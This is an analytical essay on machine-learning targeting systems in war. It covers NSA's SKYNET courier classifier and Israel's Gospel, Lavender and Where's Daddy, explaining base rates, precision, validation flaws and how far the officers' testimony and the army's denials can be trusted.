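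A similar dispute has arisen over US attacks on boats that the government accuses of carrying drugs. According to *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026), a Pentagon report in August 2026 counted no civilians among the dead. Three weeks later, *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) classed all 227 people killed in a year as civilians. The strikes continue, and one on November 30 killed six people, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026). Each civilian total depends on an earlier decision about whether people on such boats count as civilians, so neither total can show whether that decision was right.

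### SKYNET

The NSA files also describe an attempt to find unknown people by their behavior. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces a June 2012 presentation on analysts' search for couriers who carried messages for al Qaeda's leaders. The analysts searched about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. One person can have several selectors, so the number of people was probably lower.

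For each phone, software calculated 80 features of travel and use. Known couriers, for example, connected to more cell towers than typical Pakistanis because they traveled more. *SKYNET* (2015), a companion presentation also published by The Intercept, lists other signs analysts considered suspicious: phones that only received calls, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, switching off often, overnight trips, and regular journeys between Peshawar and Lahore. A trader or a long-distance driver could show several of these signs.

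The analysts first averaged the features of the known couriers and looked for phones close to that average, but this worked badly. They then trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a phone visited more than a certain number of towers, and the phone's score combines the results from all the trees.

They had only seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identifiers that they attributed to couriers. To test the model, they held back one pair, trained on the other six and 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones, and checked how highly the model scored the missing pair. They repeated this for each of the seven and assumed that everyone in the random sample was innocent. Later they added examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns.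 The table combines the results in The Intercept's copy with those in the more legible ACLU's *SKYNET*, from the American Civil Liberties Union:

| Method | False alarm rate when half the couriers are missed | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 expected |
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 |
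| Random forest, added examples | 0.008% | 21 |

Even a false alarm rate of 0.008 percent would produce about 4,400 false alarms across 55 million phones, and the earlier rate of 0.18 percent would produce 99,000. If, for illustration, 100 couriers were using phones in Pakistan, the model with the lower rate would find 50 of them, and about 1 percent of the phones it marked would belong to couriers. The analysts did not have to mark that many phones, since they could look at only the few hundred ranked highest.

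The estimates are also shaky. In a test set of 100,000 phones, a false alarm rate of 0.008 percent is eight phones. Finding four of seven couriers gives a 95 percent confidence interval for recall of about 25 to 84 percent. Adding the new examples improved the false alarm rate but slightly worsened a measure based on how high each known courier ranked, which is the sort of disagreement that tiny samples produce. In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the random forest a good algorithm but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate. If the seven couriers belonged to one network and shared its habits, the test would provide little evidence of how well the algorithm finds couriers in other networks.

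The model's top 500 contained about 33 times as many phones already under surveillance as a random 500 would, so its results were clearly not random. But the NSA monitored people for many reasons. The visible part of its surveillance list includes members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The 21 matches therefore show that the model found people who resembled those the NSA was already monitoring, a much broader category than couriers, and they provide no information about the other 479.

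The highest-scoring phone that traveled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide listed him as a member of al Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he "absolutely" denied in The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015). He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, work that requires a journalist to travel and make calls much as a courier does. Zaidan was apparently on a US watch list before SKYNET scored him. The analysts could therefore count his high score as a success, although the NSA did not explain, on the slide or elsewhere, why he was on the list.

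No document shows that SKYNET's scores led directly to strikes. The technology site Ars Technica raised the possibility that the program had killed thousands of innocent people, but the slides describe a search for couriers to investigate, present the results as preliminary and contain no list of people to kill. The slides' term for phones of interest, "tasked", refers to surveillance. Zaidan was still running Al Jazeera's bureau three years later. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was speaking about metadata in general, and his words could also describe locating the phone of a man already on a kill list.

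### From error rates to precision

The probability that a person marked by the classifier is a militant depends on the base rate p (the share of militants in the population), the recall s (the share of militants that the classifier marks), and the false-positive rate f (the share of non-militants that it marks).

A population of N people contains pN militants, of whom the classifier marks spN. It also contains (1 − p)N other people, of whom it marks f(1 − p)N. Dividing the correct marks by all marks gives the precision, and N cancels out:

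precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

In a hypothetical territory with one million adults, of whom 30,000 are militants, a classifier with 90 percent recall and a 10 percent false-positive rate would mark 27,000 militants. It would also mark 97,000 of the other 970,000 people. Only 27,000 of the 124,000 marks would be correct, a precision of about 22 percent, even though the classifier classifies 90 percent of the people in each group correctly.

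To reach 90 percent precision while still finding 27,000 militants, the software could wrongly mark only 3,000 people. That requires a false-positive rate of about 0.3 percent, more than 30 times lower than 10 percent. The "10 percent error rate" that Israeli officers reportedly gave for Lavender is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that 10 percent of all marks are wrong, which gives 90 percent precision, or that the software marks 10 percent of civilians, which gives 22 percent precision in this example.

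The base rate matters just as much as the quality of the classifier. With recall held at 90 percent, the formula gives:

| Base rate | Precision if f = 10% | Precision if f = 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 23% |
| 3% | 22% | 90% |
| 30% | 79% | 99% |

Armies rarely know the base rate well, because estimates of an armed group's size vary and people disagree about who belongs to it. Deepfake fraud detection has the same problem, and *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, as the table does, instead of giving a single figure.

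A population-wide false-positive rate also hides large differences between people. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) describes a hypothetical city with two neighborhoods of 100,000 innocent people each. A system checks 100 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least three. In the first neighborhood, each indicator has a 0.5 percent chance of matching an innocent person, and the system flags about 1,400 people. In the second, heavier surveillance raises that chance to 2 percent, and the system flags 32,300. Making each match four times as likely therefore produces 23 times as many false alarms. People who live beside militants, sell them food or report on them are much like residents of the second neighborhood, whatever the national false-positive rate.

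Collecting more data can make this worse. In another of Pollanen's examples, a system monitors 1,000 indicators, each with a 0.5 percent chance of an innocent match, and flags anyone with 15 or more. It would be practically impossible for an innocent person to match 15 indicators chosen in advance, but in a city of one million innocent people, about 226 would match at least 15 of the 1,000.

### Testing a classifier of people

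To use the formula, an army needs measured values for recall and the false-positive rate. Testers can see whether a picture contains a truck, but a phone record doesn't show whether the phone's owner is a militant. The test labels therefore come from intelligence files, which may be wrong in the same way as the model.

The label may not have a clear meaning either. An armed group may pay clerks and police officers as well as fighters, and the law does not treat them all alike. If the files list police officers as fighters, the model will learn to do the same, and a test against those files will count those labels as correct. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labeled document images, describes this effect in a harmless setting. The labeling errors ran consistently in one direction, so a model trained on the data learned to repeat them with high confidence. Software for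 finding suspicious labels could not reliably estimate the error rate, so people had to review the documents.

SKYNET's analysts treated a random sample of Pakistanis as nontargets, which is reasonable when the target is as rare as an al Qaeda courier. In the territory with 30,000 militants, however, a random sample of 100,000 adults would include about 3,000 militants. If a classifier correctly flagged 2,700 of them, they would be counted as false positives, and its measured false-positive rate would be 12.4 percent instead of 10. This makes the classifier look worse than it is. During training, however, the same mislabeling leads the model to classify militants' behavior as innocent, which lowers its recall.

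Any measured rate applies only to the decision threshold used in the test. Suppose a commander wants more targets, and staff lower the threshold until recall rises from 90 to 95 percent and the false-positive rate rises from 10 to 20 percent. The list gains 1,500 militants and 97,000 other people, and precision falls from 22 to 13 percent. Because the software has not changed, staff could still quote its old test results, even though they don't apply at the new threshold.

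War also changes how people use their phones. A model trained on peacetime phone records may treat changing handsets, switching phones off and moving house as suspicious, but civilians in a war flee bombed neighborhoods, lose power, borrow phones and buy whatever SIM card they can find. Militants who know about the tracking adapt too, as the Taliban did with their bag of SIM cards. This problem is similar to the domain shift that hurt Maven's image recognition in snow, but it is harder to notice because a displaced family does not stand out in a table of scores.

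An army can estimate the current error rate by having analysts check a random sample of marked people. If the analysts instead check the cases with the fullest files, they measure precision only among the people whom the intelligence services know best. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation, where error rates from a convenient sample can differ from the real ones. The analysts also need evidence that the model did not use, because an analyst who looks at the same travel pattern and sees the model's score beside it will often agree with the model for the same bad reason.

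Small samples add uncertainty. In *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI for policing, human reviewers judged that 25 reported events lacked support in the evidence, and an AI checker wrongly accepted one of them. That is a false-positive rate of 4 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7 and 19.5 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.3 percent would require testing it on about 1,000 randomly drawn, confirmed civilians without it flagging any of them. The army would also need to know the base rate to estimate precision from the test.

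Most classifiers eventually get feedback on their errors. When a bank wrongly blocks a card, for example, the customer complains. People killed by mistake can't report the error. Under a rule like the one in the Haymaker account, if forces killed 100 marked people of whom 22 were militants, the record could show 100 enemies killed unless relatives or investigators proved otherwise. If the next model were trained on that record, the other 78 people would be used as examples of militants.

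### Leads and independent checks

Defenders of such software reply that nobody treats a score as conclusive. The companion SKYNET presentation supports them, since it calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate travel reports and decide which matter. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that he expected the algorithm to be advisory, with analysts making the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". Caitlin Hayden, a spokesperson for the National Security Council, told The Intercept in 2014 that US assessments were "not based on a single piece of information".

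This is a good reply if the later checks are independent. In the territory with one million adults, the first classifier marked 27,000 militants and 97,000 others. Suppose a second source, such as informants who have never seen the phone data, also recognizes 90 percent of militants and wrongly accuses 10 percent of other people. If its mistakes are independent of the first classifier's, it confirms 24,300 militants and 9,700 others, and precision rises from 22 to 71 percent. A third such check raises it to 96 percent. Each check multiplies the odds that a marked person is a militant by s/f, which here is nine. However, recall falls, because only 73 percent of militants pass all three checks.

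A second check helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Another model that uses the same phone records might confirm 95 percent of the marked militants but also 80 percent of the marked civilians, because the driver's movements resemble a courier's in both analyses. That leaves 25,650 militants and 77,600 others, a precision of 25 percent, so the file is barely more reliable than before even though it now has two sources.

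The former drone operator said that US rules required at least two sources of intelligence before a strike, but that both often came from the NSA. In Yemen, where the command had almost no informants, it used the phone signal to find the target and the drone's camera to confirm it. The camera can show that a man is standing where the phone is, which catches some location errors, but it does not show whether the man is a militant or whether the phone is still his.

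Long observation can also give false confidence, because the size of a file is a poor guide to the strength of its evidence. Someone who takes a job in another town will make suspicious journeys every week for a year, but those 52 journeys are not independent pieces of evidence, since the job explains them all. Pollanen estimates that a year of daily observations contains only roughly six independent ones if behavior tends to persist for 30 days.

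An independent source can also be wrong. Early in the Afghan war, a business rival falsely told the Americans that Haji Matin, a timber trader, was a militant. US forces bombed his home and killed several of his relatives, and Matin became an insurgent leader. Human sources raise precision only if they accuse militants much more often than they accuse their competitors.

An army can also raise the base rate before it uses the software. If other evidence first narrows the million adults to 50,000, of whom 15,000 are militants, the original classifier marks 13,500 militants and 3,500 others, a precision of 79 percent. The army never runs the classifier on the 15,000 militants outside that group, which a commander under pressure to produce targets may find hard to accept.

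Screening everyone and then investigating the results avoids that loss but takes far more work. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) points out that a search for terrorists must start broad and then narrow, because a list of 200,000 suspects is useless when nearly all of them are innocent. If a proper check took one hour, checking the 124,000 marks in the example would occupy 62 analysts for a year. American procedure in Yemen and Somalia was slow enough to allow such work. Jurecic calculates from the Drone Papers that approving a target took 79 days on average, or 58 without one outlier, and crews there often held fire because they could not identify the person or lost sight of him.

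## Israeli officers' testimony on Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

No leaked document connects SKYNET's scores to a strike. In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, by contrast, Israeli intelligence officers say the army bombed people's homes on the strength of such scores. Most of their accounts became public through one journalist, Yuval Abraham, who writes for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They describe three systems that other reports often mix up:

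| | Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) | Lavender | Where's Daddy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Buildings and other structures | People | The movements of people already listed |
| Output | A recommended target | A score from 1 to 100 | An alert that a person has entered a house |
| Recipient | An analyst, who examines the object | Officers, who set a threshold and take the names above it | A targeting officer, who marks the house for bombing |

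+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) describes Gospel, drawing on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. Its *‘Lavender’* (2024) revealed Lavender and Where's Daddy, relying on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that produced human targets. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports the same six interviews, which the journalist Yuval Abraham shared with the newspaper before publication, so it is not independent confirmation. The Washington Post published its own reporting in December 2024, based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, and its sources also described Lavender's scores.

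### How Gospel proposes a building

Unit 8200 had long kept a target bank, a list of targets prepared for later attack. It covered Hamas and Hezbollah sites and people, each tied to a specific tunnel or apartment floor. According to The Washington Post, analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the air force went through the list quickly, and two people familiar with the operation said the army used Gospel to refill it with hundreds of new targets.

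Gospel draws on a data store that soldiers call "the pool", which holds intercepted communications, satellite and drone images, readings from underground seismic sensors, social media profiles and phone numbers. Hundreds of smaller programs each search part of this material for one kind of sign. Engineers trained one to look through thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. A former officer said the tools cut a week of such work to 30 minutes. Gospel combines the results and gives the coordinates of a suspected tunnel, rocket or other target.

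An analyst then vets the recommendation, and a senior officer adds it to the target bank if it passes. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) describes the same sequence but gives the software a smaller role. On a web page about its data tools, the IDF (2024) writes that Gospel "suggests" that an analyst look more closely at objects more likely to have a military connection. It says the analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve the result.

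Earlier official statements made stronger claims. On November 2, 2023, the IDF said that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". A statement quoted by the Northeast Herald said the goal was for the machine's recommendation to match completely the identification a person would make. A system that reached this goal would be very useful, but it would also weaken human review as a safeguard, since an analyst who nearly always agrees with the machine has little reason to keep looking for exceptions.

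The relationship between Gospel and Lavender is not entirely clear. +972 Magazine treats them as parallel systems, Gospel for buildings and Lavender for people. The Post calls Gospel an "umbrella system" that took in estimates from various algorithms. The two descriptions overlap in the case of a family home, a building that becomes a target because of who lives there.

### Target categories and "power targets"

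The seven sources of +972 Magazine divided the targets that Israeli aircraft struck in Gaza into four rough categories:

- **Tactical targets** are ordinary military ones, such as armed cells, weapons stores, rocket launchers and headquarters.
- **Underground targets** are mainly tunnels, some of them beneath houses that may collapse in the attack.
- **Power targets** are high-rises, residential towers and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices.
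- **Family homes** are houses that the army attacks in order to kill one resident whom it suspects of being a militant.

Three sources who had planned or carried out attacks on power targets said the attacks were meant to put "civil pressure" on Hamas by shocking the population. One had been told to look for high-rises in which half a floor could be linked to the group. The air force's chief of staff said that every such attack had a legitimate military target. People who had compiled such targets said the file usually contained some alleged link to an armed group, so both statements can be true of the same building. They disputed whether that link was the reason for bringing the tower down. By the army's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were power targets.

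The magazine's sources used the four categories to describe what aircraft hit, though Human Rights Watch (2024) reads them as a list of what Gospel identifies. The sources connected Gospel most directly with the homes of suspected militants. The army first spoke publicly of power targets in 2014, seven years before it used Gospel in an operation. The software may have found more towers that fit the category, but officers had created the category without it.

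### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

The best-known figure for Gospel's output comes from Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until early 2023. He told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that "the machine" produced 100 new targets a day during the 11-day war of May 2021. Taken literally, this is a 730-fold increase in the rate.

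The baseline of 50 targets a year is probably too low to be typical. At that rate, the army would have needed a century to prepare the more than 5,000 targets it struck in Gaza in 2014, although it must have found some of those during the fighting. Kochavi seems to have compared a slow peacetime year with a busy week of war, when new intercepts arrive every hour and everyone works longer. The Post dropped his qualification and wrote that analysts could produce 50 targets a year before Gospel.

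It is also unclear what Kochavi meant by "the machine". He had just described the Targets Administrative Division, a center the army set up in 2019 with hundreds of officers and soldiers. If he meant the whole division, part of the increase came from adding people. At 100 targets a day, the division would have produced about 1,100 over the 11 days. The Post reports that a commander from Unit 8200 later said in a lecture that the army had used data science to hit 450 targets in that war. The other 650 may have failed vetting, been saved in the target bank for later or not been worth striking.

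A source who had worked in the division said its staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist, had no time to study them in depth and were judged by how many they produced. A senior official in charge of the target bank told an Israeli newspaper in 2023 that the military could, for the first time, create targets faster than it attacked them.

### How Lavender scores people

Before the war, according to the six officers, the army marked only senior militants as "human targets", people it could kill at home even with civilians around them. An officer had to gather evidence of the target's rank, find their address and learn when they were home. After October 7, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target. That meant tens of thousands of people, most of whom Israeli intelligence did not know by name. A senior officer called B. told +972 Magazine,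 "We didn't know who the junior operatives were".

Lavender was meant to supply the names. The officers said it drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The Post's sources date the program to 2020, while B. said the army needed it for the current war. The difference may mean only that the army changed how it used the program.

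Nobody has published the full list of features Lavender uses. *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that Yossi Sariel published under a pen name while he commanded Unit 8200, describes a "target machine" that raises people's scores if they share a WhatsApp group with a known militant, change phones every few months or often change address. Sariel does not name Lavender, but three people familiar with the system told the Post that it used factors like these, along with mentions in captured Hamas files.

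Some of these signs are much weaker in wartime. By late November 2023, the United Nations counted 1.7 million people displaced within Gaza, so a change of address no longer set anyone apart. The Guardian reports that Unit 8200 adjusted the algorithm in the first weeks of the war, perhaps for this reason, but the sources did not say what the unit changed.

In a February 2023 presentation, the head of Unit 8200's AI center described a tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021, that relied on positive-unlabeled learning. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or a program built on the same technology. A program trained this way is given some known militants and a large group of unclassified people, rather than the labeled examples of both militants and civilians used in ordinary training. It then searches the unclassified group for people who resemble the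 known militants.

Suppose a territory has 30,000 militants and the army has a random tenth of them on a list. Among 100 people with a certain pattern of calls and travel, 50 are militants, so about five will be on the list. The program estimates that 5 percent of people with this pattern are on the list. Engineers who know that the list covers a tenth of all militants can multiply by ten to recover the true figure of 50 percent.

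The correction works only if the known militants are typical of the rest. B.'s remark suggests that they weren't, because Israel had mostly tracked senior men. A program trained on commanders might give a high score to a clerk who phones commanders all day and a low one to a young fighter who seldom calls anyone. The share of militants on the list is also a guess, since nobody has counted those who aren't on it. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who has analyzed Lavender from published accounts, told the German site netzpolitik.org that the score measures statistical "likeness" to known cases (*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, 2026). If so, a score of 80 doesn't necessarily mean an 80 percent chance of being a militant.

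The training data also labeled militants loosely, according to a source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender. He said the team included civil defense workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. These people do rescue or police work, and their calls look like those of other civilians who do such work. He said that using them as examples made Lavender more likely to pick out civilians when it ran on the whole population. Other sources said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defense workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

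### The threshold and the list of 37,000

Someone must decide how high a score has to be for it to produce a target. The head of the AI center said in his lecture, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and added that people of flesh and blood made the decisions.

According to B., commanders changed the score required for an attack to meet the demand for targets. On days when the officers ran out of people with high enough scores, they attacked people with lower scores, while their superiors shouted at them for more targets. At times the definition of a Hamas operative became so broad that the system "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". B. thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them, since they helped the Hamas government but hardly endangered soldiers.

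Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. B. described this as the peak of a number that "changed all the time". The length of the list depended on the threshold, and a change of a few points could have added or removed thousands of names. The IDF told the magazine that no such kill list existed.

### What "90 percent" could mean

The officers said that Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it 90 percent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. They only had to check that the target was a man, which B. said took about 20 seconds. The Guardian attributes the sampling to Unit 8200, the same unit that had built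 Lavender.

If a tenth of the 37,000 people marked were marked in error, 3,700 people were wrongly listed. The officers' testimony does not establish how many of them were killed, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and none of the officers knew how many of the listed people died. But 3,700 is a large number of people to expose to attack when the army already knew the error rate.

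The calculation treats "90 percent accurate" as precision. The phrase could have other meanings, which the reported numbers help to sort out. The table assumes about 30,000 militants, the top of the prewar estimates of Hamas's military wing:

| If 90 percent is ... | then ... | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| the share of marked people who are militants (precision) | 3,700 of 37,000 marks are wrong | Yes, it matches the reported sampling |
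| the share of all residents whom Lavender classifies correctly | it misclassifies 230,000 people | No, wrong marks and missed militants cannot exceed 67,000 |
| the share of civilians whom Lavender leaves unmarked | it marks about 227,000 civilians | No, the list would be at least six times too long |
| the share of militants whom Lavender finds (recall) | the number of wrong marks is unknown | Not with this check, which covered only people already marked |

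The 10 percent error rate is therefore an estimate of precision, unless the officers misdescribed the check. A sample of several hundred is large enough for such an estimate. If 270 out of 300 people were correctly identified, sampling error would put the true precision between about 86 and 93 percent, which means between 2,600 and 5,200 wrong names on a list of 37,000.

The definition of a correct result is much less certain. Checkers reportedly tested the sample for affiliation with Hamas, which also runs Gaza's ministries and police, so an affiliated person may not be a fighter. One officer asked whether people count as operatives if they draw no salary from Hamas but help it "with all sorts of things", or if they left years ago. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the people who trained Lavender, they would have counted a civil defense worker marked by the system as a correct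 identification.

The size of the list gives some reason to suspect this. Ninety percent of 37,000 is 33,300, more than the entire prewar estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 for Hamas's military wing. Islamic Jihad's fighters would account for part of the difference, but Lavender would still have had to find almost every militant in Gaza while making few mistakes. That is unlikely for a program built to identify people whom Israeli intelligence did not know. More plausibly, the definition was broad, or precision was lower when the list peaked at 37,000 than it was in the sample. Staff may have drawn that sample at a stricter threshold, where precision is usually higher.

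The figure also leaves out mistakes that happen after the scoring. B. said the most common error occurred when a marked man had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army then bombed that person at home. In such a case, Lavender might have marked the phone's owner correctly, and an analyst who checked the owner's file would then have recorded a correct mark even though the bomb killed somebody else.

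### Where's Daddy and the family home

A pilot needs a location to bomb, which a name and a score don't provide. A militant may spend the day in a tunnel, in a car or in a crowd. Following him until he can be attacked takes analysts and drones, so it is possible for a few dozen commanders but not for tens of thousands of junior men.

According to the six officers, the army solved this by striking people in their homes. Its surveillance data could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a house, so it only needed to know when the person was there. Where's Daddy was one of several programs that tracked thousands of listed people at once and sent an alert when one of them came home. A targeting officer then marked the house. An officer identified as A. said, "It's much easier to bomb a family's home", and added that the system was built to look for people there.

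The same design endangered families, because men tend to be home at night, when their wives and children are there too. A. said a typical calculation counted one Hamas member and ten other people in the house, usually women and children, so most of the people killed were not the target. Officers could proceed only if the expected civilian deaths were within a set limit, which two of them put at 15 or 20 for a junior militant in the first weeks of the war.

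Israel bombed family homes before it used Where's Daddy. In 2008 it attacked the houses of senior Hamas officials, saying that it had warned the families first, and +972 Magazine cites figures for 2014 that attribute about a quarter of civilian deaths to attacks on homes. Commanders decided to target every rank, and automatic tracking made this practical because one officer could wait for hundreds of people at once. One source called this "broad hunting". Another said that he once added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision, and that such decisions "were not made at high levels".

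The officers disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One said the tracking lists at first held several thousand people, including Hamas's elite Nukhba force and anyone who had entered Israel on October 7, and grew a few weeks later to include everyone Lavender had marked. Another, called E., said the bombing lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, most of it happened before the army approved Lavender's lists for general use, and Lavender's scores could have led to far fewer strikes than the length of the list suggests.

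An alert could also be out of date by the time of the strike. In the last part of the *Lavender* report, reposted by Green Social Thought, a source recalls a target whom the system placed at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Three sources described a strike on a home that went ahead without the intended target inside because nobody had checked again.

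Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but not how it works. The organization also warned that location data from cell towers or a phone's GPS is not accurate enough by itself for an attack, and that a phone's location is not a reliable guide to where its owner is. The army may have used other methods to make up for these limits in some cases. A soldier told the Post that the army obtained live photographs of people inside their homes, by means he would not describe, and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures in the Lavender database. He thought the matches seemed accurate. But some soldiers worried that a match confirmed only a man's identity, and that nobody had checked whether he was still an active member.

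The most recent testimony comes from *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that opened in Venice in September 2026. Its title is a Hebrew military abbreviation for collateral damage. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors write that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers, and had already published some of the accounts, so the film partly repeats earlier reports. In *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, Balmer (2026) reports for Reuters that officers in the film said the army collected data from thousands of hacked phones, and that the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, were enough to trigger an airstrike. This implies that someone, or some program, was listening to conversations as well as tracking phones. The phrase resembles the name Where's Daddy, but Balmer does not connect the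 practice with that system.

### The Israeli military's account

The IDF rejects much of this testimony. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it said Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

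The IDF describes the rules in more detail on its web page on data tools, which it updated in October 2026, five weeks after the film's premiere. A trained analyst must identify every target, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander, who is never the analyst, then decides whether to strike after a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm. Being in the Lavender database cannot by itself make someone a target. The IDF says the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error. The page covers Gospel and Lavender but not Where's Daddy.

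The denial that Israel uses prediction is the weakest part of this account. In a private lecture before the war, the head of Unit 8200's AI center said that his unit ranked people by their resemblance to known militants and had found Hamas missile commanders that way in 2021. He was promoting his unit's work and may have exaggerated its success, but he had no reason to invent a scoring system, and the Post's sources also described one. Perhaps the army uses the name Lavender only for the database and not for the scoring program, in which case its statement about Lavender would be technically true.

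The rules are harder to dispute because the officers mostly agree that they existed. Two people told the Post that analysts originally needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. Even with one, Lavender would not be the "sole basis" for a target, so the relaxed procedure could still have satisfied the published rule. Whether that protected anyone depends on what the human-derived intelligence was. A recent intercept of a man discussing an ambush would strongly confirm the prediction, while hearing a male voice on his phone would add almost no support.

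According to the Post, some soldiers in the army's Gaza division attacked people without confirming Lavender's prediction at all. "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work", one person said. The IDF answers such claims by describing what its procedures require. The share of machine suggestions that analysts rejected would be better evidence of whether their review was a rubber stamp, as the officers described, but the military has not published it.

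### Disagreement inside the intelligence service

Some of the sharpest criticism came from former leaders of Unit 8200. The Washington Post describes a dispute within the unit, beginning years before October 2023, over whether machine-produced intelligence was good enough and whether anyone examined it properly. After Sariel took command in 2021, he reorganized the unit around engineers, cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders who seemed to resist AI. By October 7, about 60 percent of the staff worked in engineering and technology, double the share a decade earlier. Former commanders met to discuss their concerns about what two people called a "religious attitude" toward AI.

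Internal audits gave the critics some support. One found that programs for processing Arabic misunderstood important slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic for "watermelon", to mean a bomb, and the software could not tell their conversations from those of people buying fruit. Another audit found that a language program's predictions were less accurate than a human officer's. The Post gives no figures from either audit, and both concerned language software, so they are not evidence of Lavender's error rate. They do show that the unit had reason to doubt one of the sources its targeting programs used.

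The IDF defended the tools, telling the Post that they had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. Blaise Misztal, whose Washington organization promotes US–Israeli security cooperation, said that finding enemy weapons faster shortens a war and so saves lives. B., who criticized much of what the army did, still trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His comparison is reasonable if a grieving analyst would otherwise have worked through the same number of names, but less convincing if the alternative to Lavender was a shorter list.

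One complaint was that intelligence reports to senior commanders did not say whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, although analysts could click through to the data behind a prediction. "Everything was treated as the same", a former senior official said, and he doubted that even the people writing the reports always knew the difference. A commander could therefore mistake a man's phone records and a score calculated from them for two separate sources.

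## How far the reporting on Gaza can be trusted

Readers can count one source twice, as that commander did. The Guardian's article on Lavender used Yuval Abraham's six interviews, and Abraham also co-directed *NAZA*, which The Guardian co-produced. The film's 24 interviewees can't simply be added to the earlier six, because +972 Magazine had already published some of their testimony.

### The officers and the reporters

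Testimony from six officers can show that a practice existed where they worked, but not how common it was across the army. The six may also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones who agreed to talk. In *+972 and Local Call*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, Abraham describes some sources as whistleblowers who want other Israelis to know what is happening, and others as people who speak openly because they think everything the army does in this war is justified. The second group's testimony is useful because people who approve of a practice have little reason to invent it to cause a scandal. The officers also disagreed about how long the bombing of junior militants lasted, which makes a coordinated story less likely.

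Outsiders can't check an anonymous officer's rank, post or access to the systems, but the officers have good reason to hide their names. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026) reports that Israel's culture minister accused the directors of *NAZA* of treason when hardly anyone had seen the film. The army's chief of staff promised to fight it with "every tool at our disposal". An officer who confirmed the testimony in public would risk far more than one who disputed it, so the lack of named witnesses is weak evidence against it.

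Israeli news outlets must also submit articles on security matters to a military censor, who can delete details or stop publication. The censor looks for damaging information and does not confirm that the rest is true, so an approved article may still be wrong. Readers can't tell whether the censor removed a detail that would have helped them check a claim.

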